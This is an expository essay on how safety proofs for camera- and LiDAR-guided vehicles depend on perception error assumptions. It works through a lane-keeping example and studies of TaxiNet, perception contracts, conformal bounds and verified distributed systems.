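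Engineers can also begin with an over-approximation, a set of states that is certain to contain every reachable one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this for a landing aircraft and a racing drone in *Refining Perception Contracts*. Their perception contract specifies a set of allowed reports for each true state, and it must hold at every state the system can reach. They acknowledge that this "may seem circular", because the reachable states depend on the perception component. They answer that the initial set can be very crude and still support a proof of a much stronger requirement.

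In the lane example, suppose solid barriers keep the car within 2 m of the centre whatever the camera reports. Suppose also that the camera's error is at most 0.05 + 0.5|x| across that whole range, and that the car starts within 0.5 m of the centre. The engineers can then proceed in rounds:

1. The barriers ensure |x| ≤ 2, so |e| ≤ 1.05. The earlier limit of ε + 0.2 shows that the car stays within 1.25 m.
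2. Since |x| ≤ 1.25, the error is at most 0.675 m, and the same derivation shows that the car stays within 0.875 m.

The car therefore stays inside its 0.9 m margin, and the engineers didn't assume this in either round. If they had started from |x| ≤ 0.9 because the car is supposed to stay in its lane, they would have assumed the conclusion, unless they also gave a step-by-step argument that the car can't leave.

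This method requires the engineers to know the camera's error up to 2 m from the centre, where a normally driven car rarely collects images. If the error near the barriers could reach 3 m, the first round would give a limit of 3.2 m, which is looser than the limit the barriers already provide. The engineers would then have to start from a tighter set or return to the step-by-step argument, which requires an error bound only within 0.5 m of the centre.

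## How accurate does perception have to be, and how accurate is it?

To judge a perception error bound, engineers need to compare three numbers: the bound the proof assumes, the largest bound with which the proof would still work, and the largest error the camera and its network make in use. In the lane example, the proof assumes a bound of 0.1 m and would still work with one of up to 0.7 m. In low sun the error can reach 0.8 m, which puts the car in danger because it exceeds 0.7 m.

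The perception accuracy that the proof assumes is easy to find, since the proof has to state it. Finding the accuracy the controller needs requires analyzing the controller, and finding the accuracy perception achieves requires measurements in the conditions the system will meet.

### What the taxiing aircraft needs

The taxiing study by Păsăreanu and colleagues covers the first two numbers in detail. Its network, TaxiNet, is part of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. For safety, an industry partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

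The smallest version of the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right bands, with boundaries 2.7 m from the centreline, and the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The controller uses the estimated bands to select a left turn, a right turn or going straight. When an aircraft pointing straight turns left, the model moves it one band to the left and points it left. If it then goes straight, it moves another band to the left, while a right turn straightens it. The aircraft breaks a limit if it moves beyond an outer band or turns further in the direction it already points.

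With perfect perception, an error bound of zero, the model checker found no way to break either limit. The researchers then computed the weakest assumption on the network:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, let the network report anything at all, and mark every state that breaks a limit as an error.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If the aircraft's own movement leads from a state to an error, mark that state too, because no later estimate can prevent the error.
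3. Merge the states that the assumption can't tell apart using the signals it may mention. If any of the merged states is an error, mark the result as an error.
4. Permit every sequence of signals that the model can never produce, since forbidding it would achieve nothing.
5. Delete the error states. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.

They ran this procedure twice to get two versions of the assumption. The first uses both the true positions and the estimates, and engineers can turn it into requirements for the network. The second uses only the estimates, so a monitor can check it during operation. With three bands, the second version has 7 states and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. With 101 bands, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds, although the model of the controller and aircraft had grown to 92,709 states.

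The next table lists the seven safe situations the aircraft can reach in the three-band model. The last column gives the product of the error probabilities in the paper's appendix, assuming that distance and heading errors are independent.

| True band and heading | Safe commands | Chance that the network triggers an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 0 |
| Centre, pointing left | right, straight | 0.2% |
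| Centre, pointing right | left, straight | 10% |
| Left, straight | right, straight | 1.4% |
| Left, pointing left | right | 3% |
| Right, straight | left, straight | 12% |
| Right, pointing right | left | 26% |

The accuracy the aircraft needs therefore depends on where it is. In the centre, pointing straight, it can tolerate any single estimate. In the right band, pointing right, it needs one of the three estimates, out of nine possible, that make the controller turn left.

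A single error bound would describe the required accuracy badly. Suppose the aircraft is 7.9 m right of the line and points 20 degrees to the right. If the network reports the correct heading but a position 2.6 m left of the line, the position error is 10.5 m, yet the controller still turns left as it should. Suppose instead that the aircraft is 2.8 m right of the line and points 12 degrees to the right, and the network reports 2.6 m and 11 degrees. The errors are only 0.2 m and 1 degree, but both estimates fall in the wrong band, so the controller goes straight and the aircraft counts as off the taxiway in the model.

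The second failure is largely due to the coarse bands, since a real aircraft 2.8 m from the line is still 5.2 m from the limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues list the acceptable estimates for each true position rather than giving a largest tolerable error in metres or degrees. The list is more informative but harder to compare with a measured error.

### What TaxiNet achieves

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) measured TaxiNet's error on 11,108 labelled images from the industry partner. The average error was 1.185 m in distance and 7.86 degrees in heading. Both look small compared with the limits of 8 m and 35 degrees, but an average doesn't show how large the worst errors are or where they occur.

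The study doesn't report the largest error, but it reports how often the network chose the wrong band, this time with five bands across the taxiway. TaxiNet chose the correct band for 84% of the images from the centre band, 36% of those from the far right and 25% of those from the far left. It assigned 303 of the 1,027 images from the two outer bands to the centre band. If the bands are equally wide, each of those errors was at least 3.2 m, nearly three times the average error.

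An aircraft in an outer band most needs a correction, but it may not get one if it is estimated to be in the centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the better results in the centre to training, which mostly used images of aircraft following the line. One would expect this pattern from Dean and colleagues' analysis, in which errors grow with distance from the training data. Confusing left with right was very rare, with 8 cases in the whole data set.

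They also tested a guard that rejects an image when the activity inside the network matches patterns associated with errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. It rejected 18% of the images but still missed many errors. On the images it accepted, TaxiNet predicted the right distance band 66% of the time, up from 62% without the guard, and the right heading band 76% of the time, up from 70%.

### How soon the assumption fails

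TaxiNet doesn't satisfy the weakest assumption on every image, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to examine what would happen if a monitor checked the assumption and stopped the aircraft at the first violation. They compared two versions of the network with different accuracies. For both, the probability of a violation tended to 1 as the run became longer, but it grew much more slowly for the more accurate version.

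Almost any imperfect network would show the same tendency. If the chance of a violation is p at every step, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This probability tends to 1 as the number of steps grows, for any p above zero. With p = 0.001, it is 1% after 10 steps and 63% after 1,000. With p = 0.07, it is already 52% after 10 steps. A good network can therefore be distinguished from a bad one by how fast the probability rises compared with the length of a normal run, but not by its limit, which is the same for both.

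The appendix's probabilities for one network give an idea of that rate. In the three-band model, an aircraft that starts in the centre and points straight has about a 49% chance of a violation within 10 estimates and an 88% chance within 30. After the first few steps, about 7% of the remaining runs end at each step. These figures can't be converted into a rate per minute because the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts. Still, a monitor that stops half of all runs within 10 steps would make the system hard to use. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* notes that blocking the system is safe but prevents it from operating.

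The aircraft can stay on the taxiway despite a violation. With the monitor installed, it stops first, and a PRISM check confirmed that the monitored model never breaks either limit. Some violations concern only the heading. An assumption that mentions only the estimates must also be conservative, so a sequence of estimates that could lead to several true positions counts as a violation if any of them is unsafe.

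That last reason doesn't apply to this model. The aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so a monitor can compute the true position from the estimates alone. This is why the assumption has seven states, one for each row of the table. In the model, an aircraft that carried on after a violation would always break a limit at the next step, but a real aircraft might not, because it doesn't jump sideways by a third of the taxiway at every step.

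### Racing with an ideal sensor

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened after a proof that assumed a perfect sensor. The proof concerned the F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues trained several neural-network controllers for the car in simulation and verified that they were safe in the simulated environment, using a LiDAR model derived from first principles.

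On a similar real track, the same controllers caused a number of accidents. Shiny surfaces such as metal reflected some of the laser beams away, so the sensor registered gaps where there were walls. Covering these surfaces significantly reduced accidents, which is good evidence that the reflections were the main cause. Ivanov, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that gives this account, also worked on the original experiment.

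The proof assumed that every beam returned the correct distance. The measured errors were very large, because a reflected beam registers as the sensor's maximum range. If that range is 10 m and the wall is 2 m away, for example, the error is 8 m. In their account of the accidents, Waite and colleagues don't state how much error the controllers could have tolerated.

Replacing the zero bound with an 8 m bound on every beam would have made the assumption too weak for a useful proof, because any reading could then belong to a wall almost anywhere on the track, and no controller could steer safely on that information. A workable assumption has to describe which beams can fail and where on the track. Waite and colleagues trained a classifier on real scans to predict which beams would be reflected at each position of the car, and set those beams to the maximum range. They added a component that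 cleans up the scans, and verified that the car could drive safely with the predicted reflections. The new proof covers a known cause of crashes, but it assumes the classifier predicts the reflections well enough.

They distinguish "benign" noise, which changes slowly as the car moves, from "adversarial" noise, which can change abruptly. Reflections are adversarial because a beam can suddenly disappear when the car turns slightly. In their experiments, abrupt noise changed the car's behaviour the most.

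As printed, the formal definitions of benign and adversarial noise both apply to every bounded sensor. Noise is benign if, for any limit on the distance between two positions, there is some limit on the difference between their noise. A bounded sensor's maximum reading provides such a limit, so even the reflected beams count as benign. Noise is adversarial if there is a set of positions whose noise differs by a minimum amount from the noise at every position, including themselves. No position's noise differs from itself, so only the empty set qualifies, and it does so for every sensor. The racing-car method doesn't depend on these definitions, because it labels a beam as corrupted when its error exceeds a chosen threshold.

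### Ideal cameras

A camera is harder to model than a LiDAR sensor because an image contains much more than distances. Some researchers replace the camera with a simpler model that produces an image for each position. A verification tool can then calculate the network's error from the model, so nobody has to assume an error bound. But the proof now assumes that the real camera produces only images the model can produce.

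NNLander-VeriF, a method by Santa Cruz and Shoukry for aircraft that land by camera, uses geometry to calculate how the image changes as the camera moves and turns. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, credit this approach with rigorous results for a continuous range of camera positions, but point out that it handles only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift. Păsăreanu and colleagues add that it doesn't scale to large networks.

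Katz and colleagues instead trained a generative model, a neural network that produces images, on simulated data, and verified a controller that received the generated images. Such a model can capture details that are hard to describe with geometry. However, it may not produce some of the images that the real camera takes, so Estornell and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may miss states the real system can reach. Waite and colleagues similarly criticize both this method and the first racing-car proof for not accounting for the difference between the ideal model and real data.

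In the lane example, suppose a generative model has learned only from daylight images. A tool might correctly prove that the network's error is at most 0.1 m on every image the model can generate, and therefore that the car stays within 0.3 m of the centre. The network could still be wrong by 0.8 m in low sun, which the proof doesn't cover because the model never generates such images. The 0.1 m bound looks like a result of the analysis, so a reader may not notice that it depends on an assumption about lighting.

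Engineers can at least test a generative model against real images. Waite and colleagues recommend comparing the effects of the real and generated images, such as the estimated position, the steering command or the number of unsafe events, rather than simply comparing the images pixel by pixel. A modelled reflection that is one beam away from the real one may look like a large pixel error even though the car behaves the same.

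### Small changes to the pixels

According to Estornell and colleagues, most tools for verifying neural networks use a different kind of bound. These tools check that the network's output for a given image stays nearly the same when each pixel changes by a small amount.

For instance, suppose that the network's error on a photograph of a white lane marking on a black road is 0.05 m. A tool then proves that the network's report changes by at most 0.05 m if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The error on any image altered within that limit is therefore at most 0.1 m. The error on the original photograph has to be measured because the tool shows only that the report is stable, and a network that is consistently wrong by a metre would pass the same test.

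The bound of 0.02 is an assumption about how much images vary, and everyday changes exceed it easily:

- If the light fades by 30%, the white pixels change by 0.3.
- If the image is blurred, the pixels at the edge of the marking can change by about 0.5.
- If glare covers part of the road, black pixels turn white and change by 1.
- If the camera turns just enough to move the marking sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edges also change by 1.

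The last case is the most awkward, because a person would see almost no difference in the image. Estornell and colleagues note that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so a pixel bound that allowed for it would have to be "vacuously loose". In the lane example, the bound would have to be 1, which allows every possible image, including a blank one and one from the other side of the lane. The tool could then prove nothing useful about the network's output. With a bound of 0.02, it can prove something, but only about changes smaller than those the car will encounter within seconds.

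Estornell and colleagues therefore describe the changes by their causes, dividing the scene into objects and specifying how each one can move. For a robot arm with two links, for example, the angles of the two joints determine where each link appears in the image. If the first joint is between 45 and 50 degrees, the method calculates the values each pixel could have. It then works out which commands the controller could give and which positions the arm could reach next, and repeats the process for later steps.

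The researchers tested the method on three simulated control tasks, including this arm. Software draws the images in these tasks, so they know exactly which objects appear and how those objects move. On a road, engineers would have to assume they had listed all the relevant objects and effects. That assumption would be easier to discuss than a limit on pixel changes, because an engineer can check whether the list includes, for example, a dirty lens.

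Waite and colleagues did something similar for changes in contrast and blur. They trained a generative model to add these effects to images of a simulated car that has to climb a hill. They then verified that the car reached its goal for a range of both effects, separately and together. Contrast and blur are benign by the paper's definition, so the result doesn't extend to glare.

### From one frame to a whole journey

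Researchers usually measure accuracy per image, but the assumption in a safety proof has to hold at every step. Suppose the lane car's camera keeps its error within 0.1 m on 98% of frames and misses the bound on 2%. If the misses are independent, the chance that the bound holds for 600 frames, or one minute at ten frames per second, is

0.98⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000054,

which is about 5 in a million. For a 99% chance of getting through the minute without a miss, the camera could miss the bound on only about 1 frame in 60,000.

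These figures apply to the assumption and not to the car, which needs only a bound of 0.7 m. Even larger errors may do no harm if they are brief. Suppose that every miss is an error of −0.8 m, as in low sun, and that the wind is always at its worst. If the car is within r metres of the centre, the equation of motion gives the following limits for the next step:

- after a good frame, 0.5r + 0.15
- after a bad frame, 0.5r + 0.5

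A car that starts within 0.3 m of the centre can reach 0.65 m after one bad frame, 0.825 m after two and 0.9125 m, which is over the line, after three. It can cross the line only after three bad frames in a row, because a good frame brings any car in the lane back to within 0.6 m, and two bad frames can then take it to 0.9 m at most. If bad frames are independent, the chance of three in a row at some point in 600 frames is about 0.5%.

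But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene in almost the same light. The same average of 2% can arise in very different ways:

| How the bad frames occur | Chance that the 0.1 m bound holds for 600 frames | Chance of three bad frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 in a million | 0.5% |
| In bursts of 12 frames, on average one burst per journey, at random times | 37% | 63% |
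| On every frame of 1 journey in 50 | 98% | 2% |

When the bad frames occur together in bursts, the assumption is more likely to hold for a whole journey. The car is also more likely to leave its lane, because the controller has no good frames to recover with. The case in the middle row is the most dangerous, because more than half of the journeys contain a burst and any burst is long enough to carry the car over the line. If a test report gives only the 2% average, readers can't tell these cases apart.

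In TaxiNet, lighting strongly affects both the accuracy of perception and the calculated risk that the aircraft strays too far from the line. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading band correctly for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the modelled aircraft would stray too far within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started in the centre and pointing straight. The worst-case probability was 3% in bright light, 55% in the dark, and 32% when the light changed from bright to dark halfway through.

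For comparison, they also pooled all the images, as the earlier TaxiNet studies had done. In this version, the lighting is selected anew at every step, so it can change from bright to dark between two frames. The probability of straying was then 31%, ten times the figure for a bright run and little more than half the figure for a dark one. An operator who relied on the pooled figure might reject the system for daytime use, where it does fairly well, or accept it for night use, where the risk is much higher than 31%.

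The errors on dark images were also lopsided. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network got both position and heading right for 499 dark images but reported a turn to one particular side for 621. For bright images, the numbers were 964 and 44. Random errors to the left and right would partly cancel out, but errors that consistently favour one side push the aircraft steadily off course, as the constant error of −0.8 m does in the lane example.

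Watson and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance of straying when nobody knows the order of bright and dark stretches in advance. For every stretch, bright or dark, an aircraft whose starting position meets a certain condition must have at most an ε chance of straying. If it doesn't stray, its position at the end must meet the same condition. The chance of straying in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.05, the limit for ten stretches is 40%.

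This is the formula for independent frames, but k now counts stretches of 20 steps each, so lasting darkness no longer invalidates it. If the condition on the starting position allows every position, it always holds, but ε then has to cover the worst possible start and may be too high to be useful. Within a stretch, the model still draws each error independently given the aircraft's position and the lighting, so a smear on the lens that causes the same error for several seconds would need its own scenario and set of images.

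## Does measuring the error bound, instead of assuming it, solve the problem?

Engineers can measure the camera's error to check whether an assumed bound is true, but the true bound may be too wide to prove that the car is safe. In the lane example, the proof works with the steering team's assumed bound of 0.1 m, but measurements in low sun would show that the network's error reaches 0.8 m. With a bound of 0.8 m, the earlier derivation guarantees only that the car stays within 1.0 m of the centre, and the car crosses the line at 0.9 m.

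Researchers try to avoid this dilemma by letting the bound vary with the vehicle's state or by restricting the conditions under which it must hold.

### Perception contracts

Li and colleagues require a perception contract, which gives a set of permitted reports for each true state, to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environmental condition under consideration, the real component's report lies in the permitted set.
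- Correctness: the whole system stays safe even if the component may return any report in the permitted set.

Larger sets make conformance easier to meet but correctness harder to prove. A usable contract exists only if some sets are both large enough to contain the real reports and small enough for the correctness proof to succeed.

For the lane car, the largest correct contract follows from the weakest assumption derived earlier, |x − e| ≤ 1.6. The camera reports y = x + e, so at offset x the contract permits reports from 2x − 1.6 to 2x + 1.6. At x = 0.9, for example, the camera must report at least 0.2 m.

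In low sun, the network reports x − 0.8. These reports conform at every offset in the lane except the last 10 cm on one side. If engineers test the network in low sun at offsets spread evenly across the lane, 94% of its reports will conform. But a steady wind and the network's own error drive the car into those last 10 cm and then over the line. The percentage depends on which offsets the engineers sample, and the controller may take the car to a different mix of offsets.

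### Fitting a contract to a landing aircraft

Li and colleagues' simulated aircraft starts its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point and has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on the way down. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and angles. Li and colleagues fit a contract to this system in three steps:

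1. They sample true states and lighting conditions, and record what the perception system reports for each.
2. They use ordinary regression to predict the typical report at each true state. This prediction becomes the centre of the permitted set, so a consistent bias shifts the set without widening it.
3. They use quantile regression to find a radius for each state, so that a chosen share of the recorded reports falls inside the sets.

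Since they can't test every state and condition, they replace full conformance with a probability, the chance that a randomly sampled report conforms. The number of samples they need is

n = −ln δ / (2ε²).

Here, ε is how far the true conformance may fall below the measured fraction, and δ is the accepted risk that it falls further. This ε is not the perception error bound from the lane example. The landing study set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, which gives 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples, and it used 40,000. The target was a true conformance of 90%, so the study required 91% in the data. Reducing ε to 0.001 would take about 3.5 million samples.

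The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a contract chosen before sampling. The published algorithm uses the same samples to fit the contract and to measure its conformance, which can overestimate conformance. Any overestimate may be small with this many samples, and measuring conformance on a fresh test set drawn in the same way would avoid this bias.

A contract that conforms in every lighting condition may be too loose for the safety proof. Li and colleagues therefore calculate every path the aircraft could take if perception could return any report the contract permits. If any of these paths leaves the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the reports were far from the truth, and fits a new contract. It repeats this until the proof succeeds or every calculated path from some group leaves the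 boxes. In the second case, it returns a counterexample.

They also applied the method to a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception system was so sensitive that they lowered the target conformance to 70%.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance of the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
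| Safe simulations in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe simulations in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last row is good evidence that the algorithm removed dangerous conditions. The algorithm also found combinations of conditions that an engineer might have missed. Perception failed in nearly normal ambient light when glare from a simulated sun washed out the runway, but worked in dimmer light when the same sun made up for the darkness. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it were unsafe.

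The safety theorem requires every report to conform, and neither system achieves that. In the 30 safe landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 reports conformed, and an average of around 14 per flight didn't. One aircraft left the region calculated in the proof but stayed inside the boxes. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why these flights were safe. The 30 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

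### How much of the operating range is left?

In a separate test of the landing system, Li and colleagues reported how many samples remained as they removed lighting conditions. Of 80,000 samples, 71,215 remained after three rounds and 62,638, or 78%, after six. The landing proof took 12 rounds, which would leave about 61% at the same rate, but later rounds could remove more or less. For the drone, only a region around clear air and full brightness remained.

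The share of samples removed can differ from the share of flights affected. If a runway faces west, the removed conditions might include every arrival on a sunny evening, even if they make up only a small part of the tested range. To find out what share of flights the proof covers, the operator would have to weight each condition by how often flights encounter it.

Using the remaining range also adds an assumption that the light during the approach is within it. Someone has to discharge this assumption, for example by measuring the light before each approach and using another landing method when the light is outside the range.

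### Bounds that vary with the state

A single error bound for all states has to cover the states where the error is largest, so it can be wider than necessary elsewhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and measures a separate bound for each.

They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a bound from ranked past errors. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of N runs of the system. If a new run comes from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − α its largest error is at most the k-th smallest recorded error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, k is 1,426, so the bound is the 75th largest recorded error.

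This guarantee covers a whole run, so it holds even if bad frames come in bursts. Waite and colleagues divide the states into M regions and allow each a risk of only α/M, so that the total risk stays within α. The smaller risk makes each bound larger. With seven regions that every run visits, each bound is the tenth largest error in its region instead of the 75th. The division is worthwhile only if errors differ a lot between regions.

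They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. For each of 90 time steps, they calculated the range of positions the car could occupy, and compared the widest of these ranges:

| Error bound | Widest range of possible positions |
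|---|---|
| One bound everywhere | 0.939 |
| Two regions, best result | 0.448 |
| Seven regions, best result | 0.115 |
| Earlier method, bounds vary with time | 0.225 |

The track is 1.8 units long, so a single bound left the car's position uncertain by more than half the track. The result was still worse than the earlier method's in two regions, but it was half the earlier method's in seven.

Part of that advantage came from tuning the earlier method on only 100 runs. When Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) used 200 runs in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, that method's widest range fell to 0.177. Summed over all 90 steps, the ranges were 21% smaller with seven regions than with the earlier method (4.360 against 5.508), but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

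They also tested a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. The total area the car could reach was almost the same with both methods, at 2.456 and 2.469 m², and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from about 20 to 21 cm. Most of the errors occurred near a corner. The car probably reaches the corner at about the same time in every run, in which case bounds that vary with time would capture much of the same pattern.

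Both studies record their runs with the same controller they verify. If engineers use the new bounds to improve the controller, the car will visit different states, where its camera may be less accurate, so they have to measure the error again. If no recorded run visited a region, Geng and colleagues use the bound of a neighbouring region. This doesn't weaken the guarantee for new runs from the same distribution, but nobody has measured the network's error in those unvisited regions.

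The guarantee also allows 5% of runs to violate the bounds, and these may all occur in the same conditions. In one of the earlier lane scenarios, the camera was wrong by 0.8 m on every frame of 1 journey in 50 and within 0.1 m on all the others. The bad journeys fall within the allowed 5%, so with enough recorded journeys, a 95% bound would almost certainly be no more than 0.1 m, and the team would have measured the same bound it originally assumed. The statistical claim would be correct, since the bound would hold on 98% of journeys, but it would not protect a driver setting out in low sun. Engineers can avoid this by measuring a separate bound for low sun, if they know that it matters.

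### Does the guarantee survive a change of environment?

Engineers can also measure how often perception fails and use that to calculate the probability of an accident. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that brakes automatically when it detects an obstacle. The paper's model gives each detection rate as an interval, and a model checker uses the worst value in each interval.

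The intervals have to allow for limited data and for grouping distances into bins. Suppose a detector recognises an obstacle 99% of the time at 20 m and 80% of the time at 30 m. A model with a single bin for this range might use an average of 90%, which is too high at 30 m. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate how much the rate varies within a bin and widen the interval to match. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model doesn't overstate the chance that the car is safe. Their experiments, some with the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, were consistent with this, while simpler models sometimes overstated that chance.

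These intervals describe the environment in which the engineers collected the data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check the intervals in a new environment by collecting data there and calculating the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. They can then state, with a certain confidence, that the system is safe with at least a certain probability. Conformance and correctness still conflict, because wider intervals are more likely to contain the new rates but lower the probability of safety that the model checker can prove.

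In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four new data sets from the original environment, and 0 for all ten altered environments. But the alterations were drastic enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller changes because they couldn't tell whether the old model still applied. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method would detect a moderate change, such as a slightly lower sun.

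They also calculate a confidence for each state and report the median, because the minimum was too sensitive to states with little data. But their theorem requires the new error rates to lie inside the intervals at every state. If a change in lighting ruined the lane camera's accuracy only near the edge of the lane, the median could stay high, even though the car most needs accurate reports there. A median of 0.7 therefore doesn't justify 70% confidence in the safety guarantee.

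### Correcting perception while the car drives

A perception contract maps true states to permitted reports, but a moving car has only the report. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the map by using the preimage of a report, which is the set of all true states in which the contract permits that report. If the camera reports a gap of 30 m to the car in front and the contract allows errors of up to 5 m, the true gap is between 25 and 35 m. The method uses the riskiest state in this set, so the car brakes as if the gap were 25 m.

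They tested it in CARLA on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With neural networks that detected the lane and the car in front, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The nine safe combinations were the ones in clear weather. The other five weather settings were deliberately severe, so 45 out of 54 is not a failure rate for ordinary driving. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and added only 2.8% to average journey time.

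In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the calculated set. Miao and colleagues had trained another neural network on about 5,000 examples to predict the preimage, and in new scenarios the predicted set contained the true state for 91.2% of the data. Their theorem requires 100%, so the correction still depends on conformance and can fail without it, as it did in those 12.

The theorem also requires states to be ordered by risk, so that any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. The gap to the car in front can meet this condition, because braking that is hard enough at a gap of 25 m is also hard enough at 35 m. Distance from the lane's centre, which Miao and colleagues use to illustrate risk, doesn't meet it once the car steers.

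Suppose the lane camera reports 0 and the contract allows errors of up to 0.7 m, so the car may be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.7. Both ends are equally far from the centre. If the method picks 0.7, the controller moves the car 0.35 m in the negative direction. If the car was actually at −0.7, it ends up at −1.05, outside the lane. Without the correction, the controller would have done nothing, and the car would have stayed within 0.8 m of the centre even in the worst wind.

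### When the operating range is too narrow

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their refinement algorithm always ends with a safe range or a counterexample. Each round moves the range closer to a single nominal condition, such as clear air and full brightness. If the system works with some margin in that condition, the algorithm will eventually find a range for which the proof succeeds. But that range could be tiny, in which case the proof may cover little more than a successful test flight in ideal conditions.

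In the lane example, the team could exclude low sun, then wet roads, then dusk, until only dry roads under an overcast midday sky are left. The bound of 0.1 m would be measured and true, but the proof would apply to very few journeys. If another team has restricted automated driving to night-time, the two teams' assumptions would contradict each other, just as two incompatible error bounds do, and the proof would apply to no journeys. A check of the lane model wouldn't detect this contradiction, because the model doesn't include the time of day or the sun.

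Engineers can also narrow the range of starting states until perception no longer matters. Peper and colleagues also applied their method to Mountain Car, with a goal at position 0.45. Their examples of successful verification are a car at position 0.2 moving at the maximum speed of 0.07 per step and one at 0.3 moving at 0.06. They proved that each reaches the goal within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991. In the studies of state-dependent bounds, the car started at rest near −0.5.

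Geng and colleagues give the equations of motion for a version of this task. Under these equations, a car in either of the two states reaches the goal within four steps, even at full reverse throttle. The network's reports can affect only the throttle, so the car would reach the goal whatever the network reported. The proof is therefore vacuous with respect to perception, however carefully anyone measured the error rates. Engineers can detect this with the replacement test by permitting every possible report in every state and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it provides no evidence about the network.

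## What is a proof worth if its assumption sometimes fails?

When a perception contract holds for 92% of reports, or an error bound holds on 95% of runs, the safety proof's assumption is false on some journeys. The proof gives no assurance about those journeys. Engineers disagree about how much such a proof is still worth.

Defenders of such proofs can point out that they expose design errors early. Suppose the lane car's controller steered back by 2.5 times the reported offset instead of half of it. With a perfect camera, the next offset would be −1.5x plus the wind, so the car would swing back and forth across the lane, farther each time. A wind that changed direction at every step could push it over the line on the fifth. The proof attempt fails even for ε = 0, so the designers would learn before training a network that no camera could make the design safe.

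For the original controller, the proof gives the perception team a target of at most 0.7 m for the camera's error. It also helps investigators after an accident. If the car crosses the line, the camera's error exceeded 0.7 m, the wind exceeded its limit, the car started too far from the centre, or the car didn't move as the equation describes. Investigators can check each of these against the car's records.

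Critics reply that the hard question was whether a network can keep its error under 0.7 m in low sun, not how to steer. The proof assumes the network can do this without showing it. A manager who hears that the team has a proof of lane keeping may also cut the budget for testing the camera. In their survey of assumptions, Li and colleagues list biased training data, invalid abstractions and rare events as reasons an assumption can fail, and say that nobody should then trust the guarantee.

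### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

If a proof limits where failures can come from, the bugs in verified systems should lie outside the verified parts. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested this on IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of distributed systems that keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and running it while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets and injected disk errors.

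| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | A check in a Chapar client was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules by which the servers agree on their data, and they are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols.

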